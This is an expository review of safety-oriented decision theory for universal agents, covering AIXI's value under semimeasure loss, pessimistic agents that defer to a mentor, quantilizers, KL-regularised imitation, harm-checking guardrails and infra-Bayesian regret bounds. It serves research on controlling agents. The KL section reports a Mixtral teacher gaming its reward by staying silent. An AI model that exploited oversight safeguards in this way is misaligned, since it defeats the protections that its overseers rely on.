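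Suppose the good percept has a utility of 10 and the bad one 4. Both percepts provide the first 4 units of utility, which contribute 4 × 1. Only the good percept provides the other 6, which contribute 6 × 0.5. The Choquet integral is therefore 7. The lowest expected utility over the core is also 7, because the worst distribution gives each percept a chance of 0.5. A theorem of Gilboa and Schmeidler shows that these two values are always equal for bounded utilities and semimeasures of this kind.

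| Treatment of the unassigned 0.2 | Value |
|---|---|
| Death, with a utility of 0 | 6.2 |
| Ignorance, assuming the worst continuation | 7 |
| Normalisation, scaling the other probabilities up to one | 7.75 |

The Choquet value also equals AIXI's ordinary value when rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward. The worst continuation of any history then gives a reward of 0 forever, which adds nothing to the return, just as death adds nothing. AIXI therefore already maximises a worst-case expected utility under the usual choice of rewards.

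This is a mild form of pessimism. AIXI still averages over its environments and assumes the worst only about the probability they leave unassigned. An agent that took the worst case over AIXI's entire list would be indifferent between all policies, because some environment on the list pays 0 whatever the agent does. (Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent avoids this by considering only plausible models.)

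The same value is also an ordinary expected utility if we count histories that end as outcomes and give each the utility of its worst continuation. AIXI therefore avoids the plan reversals that affect many worst-model agents. Wyeth and Hutter note that a policy that is best at the start remains best later, except after histories with probability zero.

### Why the list of rewards matters

The equality holds only if 0 is a possible reward. In the perilous environment the only rewards are 1 and 2, and Wyeth and Hutter note that this makes the Choquet value of always taking action 2 higher than ⅔. They don't give the exact value, but it follows from their definitions. The interaction ends after exactly k rewards with probability 2^−(k+1), and the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 at every later step.

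| Rewards received before the end | Probability | Return so far | Worst continuation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 | 1 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 3/4 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1 3/4 | 1/8 | 1 7/8 |

After k rewards the total is 2 − 2⁻ᵏ, so the Choquet value is

Σ 2^−(k+1) · (2 − 2⁻ᵏ) = 2 − ⅔ = 4/3

This is higher than the safe policy's value of 1, so the agent takes the risky action. The worst outcome it can assume from its list of rewards is a reward of 1 forever. Adding 0 to the list would bring the value back to ⅔ and reverse the choice, even if the perilous environment never gave a reward of 0.

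An agent that interprets the loss as death treats an ending as a reward of 0 forever, while an agent that interprets the loss as ignorance treats an ending as the lowest possible reward forever. Adding a constant to every reward therefore doesn't change which policy the second agent prefers. With rewards of 0 and 1, it values the risky policy at ⅓ and the safe one at 0. With rewards of 1 and 2, it values them at 4/3 and 1.

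The two readings can lead to opposite choices when rewards are negative. Suppose rewards range from −2 to 0, and the agent can either receive −1 forever or end the interaction. An agent that reads the ending as death values it at 0 and ends the interaction, while one that reads it as ignorance values it at −2 and carries on. The tripwire that Martin and colleagues suggest would therefore fail in an agent that reads the loss as ignorance.

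Ignorance alone doesn't justify assuming the worst, as Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge. An agent could instead normalise its beliefs, or use Hurwicz's rule to blend the best and worst continuations. In his post, Wyeth describes the result as one line of evidence that pessimism might be a natural response to ignorance. The match with AIXI's ordinary value is weak evidence for that, because it depends on the convention that the lowest reward is 0, and the argument from computability is stronger.

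### What pessimism makes computable

Wyeth and Hutter show that the Choquet value of the best policy is lower semicomputable if the utility is also lower semicomputable, continuous and never negative. This means a program can keep improving its estimate of that value without ever lowering it. The estimate starts from the worst case for every continuation and can only rise as the program finds more of the probability that a model assigns to particular histories.

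A program generally cannot approach the value from below when the agent interprets the loss as death and some rewards are negative. When the program raises its estimate of the probability of a history with a reward of −1, its estimate of the value falls. If no reward is positive and 0 is a possible reward, a program can approach the value from above, but typically not from below.

AIXItl is a version of AIXI that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. With a strong enough proof system, theorists can use lower semicomputability to show that AIXItl converges to AIXI as those limits increase.

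Having lower semicomputable values doesn't make a best policy computable. To choose an action, the agent has to compare two values, and it can't tell from two rising estimates which will end up higher. Lower semicomputability also doesn't improve the known result for policies within a margin ε of the best, which need only limit computability. Bayesian updating divides one probability by another, and the result is often no longer lower semicomputable. An agent can skip this division when it compares policies, since dividing all their values by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

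The treatment of endings matters more for computability in Hutter's 2005 definition of AIXI with an unlimited future, which counts rewards only in histories that never end. *On the Computability of AIXI* describes an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the interaction, while the other gives a tiny reward and continues forever with no more rewards. Under the 2005 definition, the agent chooses the tiny reward. For some universal machines, every limit-computable policy also falls short of the best value by more than some fixed margin. If the agent instead counts every reward it receives, whether or not the history ends, limit-computable policies can come within any positive margin of the best value.

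### Unbounded utility

With finitely many actions and percepts, every continuous utility function is bounded, because after some fixed number of steps, later events can change the utility by at most 1, and there are only finitely many histories of that length.

A universal agent has a strong reason to accept this limit. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) studied an agent that feeds a number into an unknown computable function and whose utility depends on the output. If the agent's utility function is computable, its expected utilities converge if and only if the utility function is bounded. In 2009 de Blanc extended the argument to agents that act and observe repeatedly.

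Large numbers can have short descriptions. A 50-character program can output 10^(10^10). At 8 bits per character, its weight is roughly 1 in 10^120, which does little to offset a payoff of that size.

The general proof follows the same idea. Let B(n) be the largest output of any of the first n programs that halt, with all programs listed in a fixed order. For any computable function f, B(n) exceeds f(n) for infinitely many n. Because the utility is computably unbounded, a program can convert each halting program into an environment whose utility is at least as large as that program's output. The prior gives each environment built from the first n programs a weight of at least 1/f(n), for some computable function f. Whenever B(n) exceeds this f(n), the environment built from the program that outputs B(n) has a utility that, multiplied by its weight, is at least 1. This happens for infinitely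 many n, so the sum has no finite value.

If utility is unbounded only above, every policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined, and if it is unbounded in both directions, every policy's expected utility is undefined. In either case, the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies. More evidence doesn't help as long as utility remains unbounded given what the agent has seen. For any finite history, infinitely many of these environments have predicted every percept correctly, and Bayes' rule never lowers the weight of such an environment.

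De Blanc considers four possible ways to avoid divergent expected utility, the simplest of which is to bound the utility function. Considering fewer environments could also work, but the agent would no longer be universal. The theorem doesn't cover utility functions defined over the world itself instead of over percepts, but their expected values might still diverge.

The remaining option is a utility that no program can compute, such as the length of the shortest program that generates the agent's percepts. This utility is unbounded, but its expectation can be finite because utility can grow far more slowly than the programs' weights shrink. For example, if each program on a list has half the weight of the one before, the millionth has a weight of 2^−1,000,000, but about 20 bits are enough to specify its place on the list, and hence what it does.

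### Knowledge as the only goal

Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents have a utility function that doesn't use rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that they are appealing because what counts as knowledge depends only on the agent's models and prior, and because exploration is the agent's only goal, so it doesn't have to balance exploring against collecting rewards.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives two simple utility functions. The Square agent's utility for a history h is −ξ(h), and the Shannon agent's is −log ξ(h), so both prefer histories to which they assigned a low probability ξ(h). This works well in a deterministic world, where the agent can be surprised only by something it didn't know.

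In a random world, noise can distract a Shannon agent. Suppose the agent has ten steps, and at each one it can either toss a fair coin or pull a lever that reveals which of two environments it is in. It is already 90% sure which one. Each toss gives it 1 bit of expected surprise, while the lever gives 0.47 bits the first time and none after that. The agent therefore tosses the coin ten times and learns nothing about which environment it is in.

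Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, prove a similar result for a machine whose alarm will ring either once, at a time the agent doesn't know, or never. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and the other keeps displaying random digits and colours whose odds the agent already knows. Agents that maximise step-by-step versions of the Shannon and Square rewards choose the display for every discount factor below 1.

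Another version of Orseau's agent maximises information gain, which is the expected reduction in its uncertainty about which environment it is in. This agent pulls the lever, because a coin with known odds provides no information. Viteri and colleagues call one policy a strictly better explorer than another if its records are enough to simulate what the other would have observed, but not the reverse. They prove that the better explorer always has a higher total information gain if there are finitely many possible environments, each with some prior probability, and the agent doesn't discount. AIXI considers infinitely many environments, so this result doesn't automatically apply to it.

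*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy but may never learn what its other actions would have done, while the information-seeking agent learns both. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp explores when the expected information gain is above a threshold and pursues reward otherwise. In stochastic computable environments, with suitable discounting, the average gap between BayesExp's value and the best possible value goes to zero. Leike and Hutter construct a limit-computable version with the same guarantee.

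Semimeasure loss is also a problem for knowledge-seeking agents. Leike and Hutter describe an agent with two equally likely models. With probability 0.1, action α produces the percept 0 in one model and 1 in the other; otherwise the interaction ends. Action β produces 0 with probability 0.5 in both models and otherwise ends the interaction. Only α can reveal which model is true. But an entropy-seeking agent that uses the raw probabilities values α at 0.43 bits and β at 0.5, because it counts uncertainty about whether the interaction will end as information to be gained. Normalising the probabilities raises α to 1 bit and lowers β to 0, so the agent chooses α. But normalising also removes from the calculation the 90% chance that α ends the interaction before the agent learns anything.

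## What does a Bayesian agent do if it plans for the worst model it still finds plausible?

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that uses Bayesian weights to decide which models of its environment are plausible, then plans for the worst of those. It falls between AIXI, which averages over its list of environments, and an agent that assumes the worst about the entire list. Because the weights change with the evidence, so does the set of plausible models, and the agent needs no separate rule for discarding models.

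### How the agent picks its models

At each step, the agent does three things:

1. It updates every model's weight by Bayes' rule.
2. It ranks the models by weight and keeps them from the top down until their total weight exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses.
3. It finds the policy whose lowest expected return under any of the kept models is highest, and takes that policy's next action.

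If the weights are 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, an agent with β = 0.85 keeps two models and an agent with β = 0.95 keeps three. The agent plans with its single most probable model when β is near 0 and considers almost every model it can't rule out when β is near 1. Within the set, a model with a weight of 0.08 counts as much as one with 0.6.

Suppose the agent repeatedly faces the earlier choice between the safe 40 and the gamble, with β = 0.85 and equal credence in H (a 0.9 chance of winning) and L (0.3). It keeps both models, so it values the gamble at 30. After two wins, its credence in H would be 0.9, so it would drop L and value the gamble at 90. If it then lost once, its credence in H would fall to about 0.56 and it would consider L again.

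### Why it needs a mentor

On its own, this agent will never see those two wins. The safe action is best in the worst model, and playing safe reveals nothing about the gamble, so the agent's credences stay at a half. Planning to try the gamble once and stop after a loss has a lower worst-case value than always playing safe, because even one attempt loses 10 on average under L. A Bayesian with the same credences gambles immediately.

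Cohen and Hutter add a mentor, who can choose an action for the agent when asked. The mentor could be a person or a policy that the designers know to be safe. The agent keeps weights on possible mentor policies too, and updates them when it sees what the mentor does. To decide whether to ask, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor, according to their weights, and compares three numbers:

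- X is the expected return of following that mentor policy in that world.
- Y is the best worst-case return that the agent can get by its own policy.
- Z is random positive noise, for example a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 2.

The agent defers if X > Y + Z, or if Y = 0.

Suppose the agent knows that the mentor always gambles. With returns on a scale from 0 to 1, playing safe gives Y = 0.4. Half the time the agent draws H, so X = 0.9 and it defers if Z is below 0.5, which has probability 1/4. Otherwise it draws L, so X = 0.3 and it doesn't defer. It therefore defers on about one step in eight. If the mentor's first gamble wins, this rises to about one in five. If the second also wins, Y rises to 0.9 and the agent gambles without deferring.

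### Matching the mentor

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the value of the mentor's, and the probability of deferring goes to zero. Both results require the true environment and the mentor's true policy to be among the agent's hypotheses. Rewards must lie between 0 and 1, and the rewards the agent actually receives must stay above some fixed positive minimum, so a loss in the example would have to give a reward slightly above 0. The agent can still consider a reward of 0 possible, but because it never receives one, Y = 0 happens only finitely often.

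The proof relies on the kept models eventually predicting the results of the agent's behaviour correctly, because models that keep getting them wrong lose their weight. Once the models agree, taking the minimum over them doesn't lower the estimated value of that behaviour. If the mentor's policy continued to look better by some margin, the agent would keep deferring, learn what the mentor's actions lead to, and then choose them itself.

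This guarantee compares the two policies from wherever the agent currently is, so an agent that has fallen into a trap only has to do as well as the mentor would in the same trap. It also gives no time by which the agent must do this well. Cohen and Hutter note that in general environments, traps make it impossible to bound how much an agent loses while learning.

The agent can do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between heads, which gives a reward of 1, and tails, which gives ½. For any β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run. Cohen and Hutter also expect the agent to outperform people on harder tasks, because people often miss patterns that their own observations make 99% certain. Their argument for this is informal, and they have no theorem for it.

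The general agent is also intractable. Cohen and Hutter give an algorithm that approximates it, but with a discount factor of 0.99 and a margin of 0.01, it has to look 459 steps ahead. With two actions and two possible percepts, that means about 10^276 histories. Cohen and Hutter's algorithm also simplifies the objective by choosing the worst model again at every step. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 only on odd steps in one model, and only on even steps in the other. Taking it for two steps gives a total reward of 1 in either model, but the algorithm would value this at 0.

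### Avoiding events that have never happened

Cohen and Hutter's main safety result concerns any event E that hasn't happened yet, such as a particular kind of accident. If β is close enough to 1, the agent will probably never cause E unless the mentor has already done so. The designers don't have to describe E to the agent, or even know how to describe it.

The proof uses a twin of the true environment that is identical until E happens and then gives a reward of 0 forever. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so evidence can't change the ratio of their weights, c. As long as the twin is in the agent's set of plausible models, any policy that causes E immediately has a worst-case return of 0. The agent therefore chooses another policy, or defers if every policy has a worst-case return of 0.

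The twin stays in the set if its weight stays above 1 − β, because the models that the agent leaves out have a total weight below that. The weight of the true environment can fall through bad luck, but the probability that it ever falls to a fraction 1/k of its starting value w is at most 1/k. Combining these facts gives

P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

Suppose the true environment starts with a weight w of 0.01 and describing E takes 10 extra bits, so c is about 0.001. For the probability to be at least 99%, β has to be about 0.9999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which could raise w considerably before the agent takes over. If w reached 0.5, a β of about 0.999995 would be enough.

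The twin must also be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every model that runs within certain limits on time and memory, and by considering only events that a program can detect within similar limits.

For any given event there is a suitable β, but no single β works for every event. Every step makes something happen for the first time, even if it is only a new sequence of actions, so an agent that avoided all such events could not act. The more complicated an event is, the smaller c is and the closer β has to be to 1. The designers can therefore choose β without knowing what the disaster is, but they need some idea of how complicated it would be to describe.

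The theorem also applies to welcome events, so an agent cautious enough to avoid a simple kind of accident will also avoid an equally simple kind of breakthrough until the mentor has produced one. The protection depends on the mentor, who could cause the accident when the agent asks for help.

### Planning for the best model

Cohen and Hutter got their formula by reversing the one in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012). That paper defines an agent that chooses the policy with the highest return under any single model in its set. In the gambling example, this agent values the gamble at 90, tries it, and finds out how often it wins.

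Suppose the optimist has a finite set of deterministic models, one of which is true, and discards each model when an observation contradicts it. It always follows the policy with the highest return that any remaining model predicts. Either it gets that return, or an observation contradicts the model and the optimist discards it. It can discard only finitely many models, so it eventually acts optimally.

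An optimist tries an uncertain option only if no alternative has a better best case. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) compares an option that returns between 0 and 0.3 with one that returns between 0.7 and 0.8. Some agents would try the first because it is more uncertain, but an optimist ignores it because even its best case is worse than the other's worst case. If a third option returned between 0.2 and 0.85, an optimist would choose it, while a pessimist would choose the one that guarantees at least 0.7.

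"Acting optimally" again means acting optimally from the agent's current position. Sunehag and Hutter point out that an agent could satisfy such a guarantee by destroying itself, since it would make no mistakes afterwards. In one of their examples, one of two actions leads to the maximum reward forever and the other to the minimum, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The optimist picks one and may be stuck with the minimum. If the minimum is 0, both actions are worth 0 to the pessimist, so it asks its mentor, which only helps if the mentor knows the answer. They also consider an agent that first rules out any action that might be disastrous and then chooses optimistically, but here it would rule out both. They conclude that no agent can guarantee a good outcome in every environment.

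### Sampling from trusted behaviour

The quantilizer is a way to limit harm that takes much less computation and doesn't need a set of models. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed it in 2015. It starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility, then samples from the top fraction q of the distribution instead of taking the best action.

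The bound on harm follows in two steps. Let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution. The top fraction has a total probability of q, so the quantilizer takes each action in it with probability p(a)/q, and never takes the others. No action is more than 1/q times as likely as before. For any cost c(a) that is never negative, the quantilizer's expected cost is therefore

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ [p(a)/q] · c(a) = (1/q) × (expected cost under the trusted distribution)

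where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a. At q = 0.1 the expected cost can be at most 10 times that of the trusted distribution, and at q = 0.01 at most 100 times. The agent doesn't have to know what the cost is. A maximiser has no such bound, because it may always choose an action that a person would almost never take.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) treats this as a worst-case problem. The agent knows its stated utility, but all it knows about a further, hidden cost is that the expected cost under the trusted distribution is at most k. In the worst case, the whole cost falls on the actions whose probability the agent has increased the most, so a quantilizer can guarantee its average stated utility minus k/q. With the best value of q, no other way of choosing actions has a better guarantee.

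For example, suppose the stated utility of trusted actions is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and k is 2.

| q | Average stated utility | Largest expected hidden cost | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 50 | 2 | 48 |
| 0.2 | 90 | 10 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 20 | 75 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 200 | −100.5 |

The best choice here is q = 0.2. Selecting more strictly adds little stated utility and greatly increases the possible hidden cost.

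The bound fails if actions can have hidden benefits as well as hidden harms. Suppose one rare action has a hidden benefit of a million units, and another, equally rare, has a hidden harm of the same size. Their effects cancel out under the trusted distribution, but a quantilizer may discard the first action and keep the second. Carey shows that only pure imitation has a guarantee in such cases, and considers such hidden effects realistic for a fully autonomous agent, whose actions can have very distant consequences.

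MIRI's *New paper* (2015) acknowledges that repeated decisions are another problem. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten decisions, a particular sequence of ten actions can be ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilization to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm.

### When the trusted behaviour is a prediction

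Designers rarely have a trusted distribution to sample from. They have examples of what people did and a model that predicts what people would do. The quantilizer's bound then depends on the model's expected cost, which may be much higher than a person's.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for a similar safeguard. Developers of language models often train a model to earn reward while limiting its KL divergence from a "base" model that imitates people. This divergence is the average logarithm of how many times more likely the agent's actions are under its own policy than under the base model. For a quantilizer with q = 0.1, it is at most 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10.

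"RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do" proves that limiting how far an agent can diverge from an ideal Bayesian imitator may offer little protection. The proof again uses a twin, but here the twin makes the agent less safe. For every program that predicts a person's behaviour, there is a slightly longer one that makes the same predictions until some event happens for the first time, and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns nearly the most reward. No past data can rule this program out, so the imitator must give some probability to behaviour that the person would never show. The agent can then adopt that behaviour with only a small increase in divergence, which depends mainly on how long it takes to describe the event and the agent's goal. More training data reduces the problem extremely slowly, because simple events keep happening for the first time.

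Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this argument on a language model, Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and earned reward when a student, played by another copy, replied in a positive tone. An empty reply counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a total divergence of 20 allowed per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, so that the student said nothing back. Most of the divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model predicted more silence. With a limit of 10, the teacher did this only some of the time. Another language model judged the original teacher better in 85% of comparisons with the limit-10 version and 89% with the limit-20 version. The experiment shows that an agent can exploit an imitator's tolerance for simple behaviour. It doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general, because silence is simple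 for unrelated reasons.

One proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the person assigns to it. Suppose one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and another gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The minimums are 0.3 and 0.5, and the imitator asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.2. If the true model of the person is among the plausible ones, the imitator is no more likely than the person to take any given action. An agent that stays within a given divergence of the imitator is therefore also within that divergence of the person, and can never do anything the person would certainly not do.

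The imitator keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. With weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02, it keeps two models at α = 0.1 and three at α = 0.05. If α is below δ times the true model's starting weight, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Like the pessimistic agent, the imitator becomes less likely to ask for help over time.

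Nobody had a practical way to build this imitator when Cohen and colleagues wrote. They suggest that an ensemble of models might approximate it, but hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, because the ensemble might miss a plausible model.

### Being pessimistic only about harm

An agent can also average over its models when it pursues reward, and assume the worst only when it checks for harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that works like this. It uses the α rule to select plausible theories, finds the one that gives a proposed action the highest probability of harm, and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Under the same condition on α, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm does not exceed this estimate at any time.

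This adds a usable safety check to the earlier work, since another system can propose the actions and the guardrail only has to evaluate them. It still depends on the assumption that the true theory is on the list. It can also be far too cautious, as Bengio and colleagues found in a test where an agent chose among ten actions for up to 25 steps. The agent knew the features of each action but not which features produced reward, and a reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode.

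When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. When α was close to 1, it blocked few actions and the agent often died. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the probability of harm over all theories, sometimes with fewer deaths and sometimes with more.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the values of α that worked tolerably. With 1,024 theories given equal starting weights, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005, and above about 0.001 there is no guarantee. In practice the guardrail overestimated harm much more often than the theorem requires, but at high values of α it usually underestimated the harm of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

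Bengio and colleagues leave open how to limit this excess caution, but suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help. They also expect the set of plausible theories to be much harder to approximate than the Bayesian weights, because one overlooked theory can change the maximum even if its weight is too small to affect the average.

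## Can an agent average over some uncertainty and assume the worst about the rest?

The guarantees for Bayesian agents, including the pessimistic agent that plans for the worst plausible model, mostly assume that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, relaxes this assumption. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent assumes the worst distribution in each set, but still uses a prior to average across hypotheses.

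### Why an agent can't model its whole world

An agent has to work with many hypotheses at once, so each must take less computation than the agent. Exactly modeling a world that contains the agent takes at least as much computation as the agent does, so such a model can't be one of its hypotheses. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy adds that self-prediction leads to a paradox, because an agent that knew a prediction of its own next action could do the opposite.

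Kosoy concludes that a Bayesian agent is wrongly certain that the world is simple enough for it to compute. Adding more computable models to its prior doesn't help, because their average is also a model of limited complexity. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) uses this argument to motivate the theory.

Suppose the world consists of two bits and the agent gives no weight to the possibility that both are 1. If it sees that the first bit is 1, it becomes certain that the second is 0. If the second bit is really 1, the agent may act very badly.

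Also, an agent that learns well when one of its hypotheses is true can fail when none of them is. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, a critical assessment of infra-Bayesianism, gives an example. An agent has a good action and a bad one, and sees a bit after each action. In all its hypotheses, the bits are independent draws. It takes the bad action as long as the bits alternate between 0 and 1, and switches permanently to the good action when the pattern breaks. Under any of the hypotheses the pattern soon breaks, so the agent takes only about two bad actions on average. But if the real bits keep alternating, the agent takes the bad action forever.

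The agent could add a hypothesis in which the bits alternate, but the flaw could then involve some other regular sequence that every hypothesis makes extremely improbable.

### Hypotheses that leave things open

Kosoy's basic example is an endless sequence of bits in which every second bit is 0. The matching infra-Bayesian hypothesis is the set of all distributions that make those bits 0 with certainty. The other bits can follow any pattern, even one that no program can compute. A Bayesian who is equally certain of the zeros still has to choose probabilities for the other bits.

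In the simplest version of the theory, each hypothesis Hᵢ is a credal set with a prior weight w(i). The agent then values a policy π at

Σ w(i) · min E[u | π, μ], over every distribution μ in Hᵢ

Suppose an agent again chooses between a safe 40 and a gamble that pays 100 or nothing. Under one hypothesis, the chance of winning is exactly 0.9. Under the other, it is somewhere between 0.1 and 0.5. An agent that weights the hypotheses equally and assumes the worst within the range values the gamble at ½ × 90 + ½ × 10 = 50, so it takes the gamble. An agent that assumed the worst across both hypotheses would value the gamble at 10. A Bayesian that replaced the range with its midpoint would value it at 60.

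This is still a worst-model objective. Its set of models contains every distribution we can get by picking one distribution from each hypothesis and averaging them using the prior. Across this set, the gamble's chance of winning ranges from 0.5 to 0.7, and the gamble's value under the worst model is again 50.

The prior limits how much far-fetched hypotheses affect the agent's choice. Suppose the agent also gives a weight of 5% to the hypothesis that anything might happen, whatever it does. Both options are worth 0 under that hypothesis, so the gamble's value falls to 47.5 and the safe action's to 38, and the agent still gambles. If the agent instead added the hypothesis to a credal set without a weight, both options would be worth 0 and it would have no reason to prefer either.

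A reader of the original posts worried that the agent would destroy useful resources to keep them from an imagined enemy. Appel answered that this depends on the weights the agent gives its hypotheses. Suppose a hostile hypothesis has a weight of 1%, and destroying the resources gains 20 units if it is true and loses 1 unit otherwise. The expected gain is 0.2 and the expected loss is 0.99, so the agent leaves the resources alone. If the hostile hypothesis had a weight of 5%, the agent would destroy them.

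### An update that keeps the value of other branches

An agent needs more than a credal set to learn as it goes and still keep to its original plan. In the urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow, an agent that updates each distribution separately prefers the "black or yellow" ticket at first, but would switch after learning that the ball isn't yellow.

Kosoy and Appel replace each distribution with an affine measure, or a-measure. In the simplest case this consists of a distribution μ, a scale λ and an offset b, neither of which can be negative. It values a payoff f at

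λ · E[f under μ] + b

At the start, λ is 1 and b is 0, so this is the ordinary expected value. When the agent receives some news, each a-measure changes in three ways:

- μ becomes the usual Bayesian update of μ.
- λ becomes λ times the probability that μ gave to the news.
- b increases by λ times the expected payoff from the branches that the news has ruled out, counting each branch's payoff in proportion to its probability.

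In the urn example, both tickets win on yellow, so under each model the offset after the news "not yellow" is the chance of yellow.

| Black balls | Scale | Chance of black after the news | Offset | "Black or yellow" | "Red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 30 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 60 | 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The lowest value in each of the last two columns is the same as before the news. "Black or yellow" still guarantees 2/3 and "red or yellow" still guarantees 1/3, so the agent keeps its ticket. With the scale but not the offsets, the agent would switch. It would no longer count what the tickets pay on yellow, so "black or yellow" would guarantee 0, its value in the model with no black balls, and "red or yellow" would guarantee 1/3.

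The full rule then rescales the whole set so that a payoff of 0 everywhere is worth 0 and a payoff of 1 everywhere is worth 1. The urn's set already meets both conditions. If the agent has only one distribution, the scale and offset are the same for every option that agrees on the excluded branches, so the rule gives the same choices as Bayes' rule.

This agent, like one that commits to a policy at the start, stays consistent by letting payoffs it can no longer receive affect its choices. If both tickets lost on yellow, every offset would be 0, and the agent would pick red over black after hearing the same news.

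An infra-Bayesian agent needs to know what it would have earned in the excluded branches, which may require working out what it would have done there, though it doesn't have to write down a complete policy in advance. Kosoy acknowledges that Gilboa and Schmeidler published an equivalent update rule in 1993, and considers the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism to be combining such beliefs with reinforcement learning theory. Kosoy has also said that good learning algorithms seem more important in practice than a good update rule.

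### What the regret bounds guarantee

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) proves limits on how much reward an agent loses while it learns which hypotheses are true. In each round, the agent chooses an action a and sees an observation, from which it can calculate a reward between 0 and 1. Each hypothesis is a model M that gives a set M(a) of probability distributions over observations for each action a. The model is true if the actual distribution is always in that set. Within the set, the distribution can change every round and can depend on everything the agent has done so far.

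The best reward per round that a model guarantees is

V(M) = max over a, of min over μ in M(a), of E[reward]

An agent's regret against M after T rounds is T · V(M) minus its expected total reward, in the environment consistent with M where this difference is largest. The agent has learned a class of models if its regret against each model grows no faster than Tᵖ for some p below 1.

Suppose two models of a slot machine are both true. One implies that arm 1 pays at least 0.4 per round on average, and the other implies that arm 2 pays at least 0.7. An agent with low regret against both must earn at least about 0.7 per round in the long run. If arm 1 always pays 0.9 but no model in the class implies this, the agent can stay with arm 2 and have no regret. Regret here compares the agent's earnings with what its true models guarantee, which may be much less than the best it could have earned.

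The usual benchmark in adversarial learning is the best fixed choice in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy avoid it because earlier work found robust decision problems where regret against that benchmark grows exponentially with the length of an episode. Their benchmark is weaker, which makes learning possible in these problems.

Their algorithm uses an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each model has its own bettor, which reliably gains wealth if the model is true and the market's predictions are far from consistent with it. An extra, pessimistic bettor gains wealth when the market predicts too much reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that total wealth can't grow, which means no bettor can keep winning and the market's errors must stay limited. The agent then chooses actions that do well under the models it can't yet tell apart, or that help to tell them apart.

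The regret is at most the sum of three terms:

2T · D(ε) + A + 2Tδ

D(ε) measures how much reward the agent may have to give up per round because models within a distance ε of its current estimate look alike. A is the total amount by which the estimator overpredicts reward, and δ is the chance that the estimator's error bounds fail. For 1,000 models, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1%, ε is about 0.035, A is about 470, and the last term is 200. Overprediction and the possible failure of the bounds therefore reduce reward by at most about 0.07 per round. The rest of the loss depends on how hard the models are to distinguish.

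The agent can learn the class if D(ε) shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T. If D(ε) shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can learn the class. The upper and lower bounds don't match. For example, when D(ε) shrinks like the square root of ε, the upper bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring estimation error, and the lower bound grows as T^(1/2).

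Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to robust Markov decision processes, where each hypothesis gives a set of possible probabilities for the next state instead of exact ones. Each episode has H steps, and there are S states and A actions. Their regret bound over T episodes is proportional to H · √(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas an earlier bound for such problems grew as T^(2/3). With 100 times as many episodes, the new bound on regret per episode falls to a tenth of its value, compared with about a fifth for the earlier bound.

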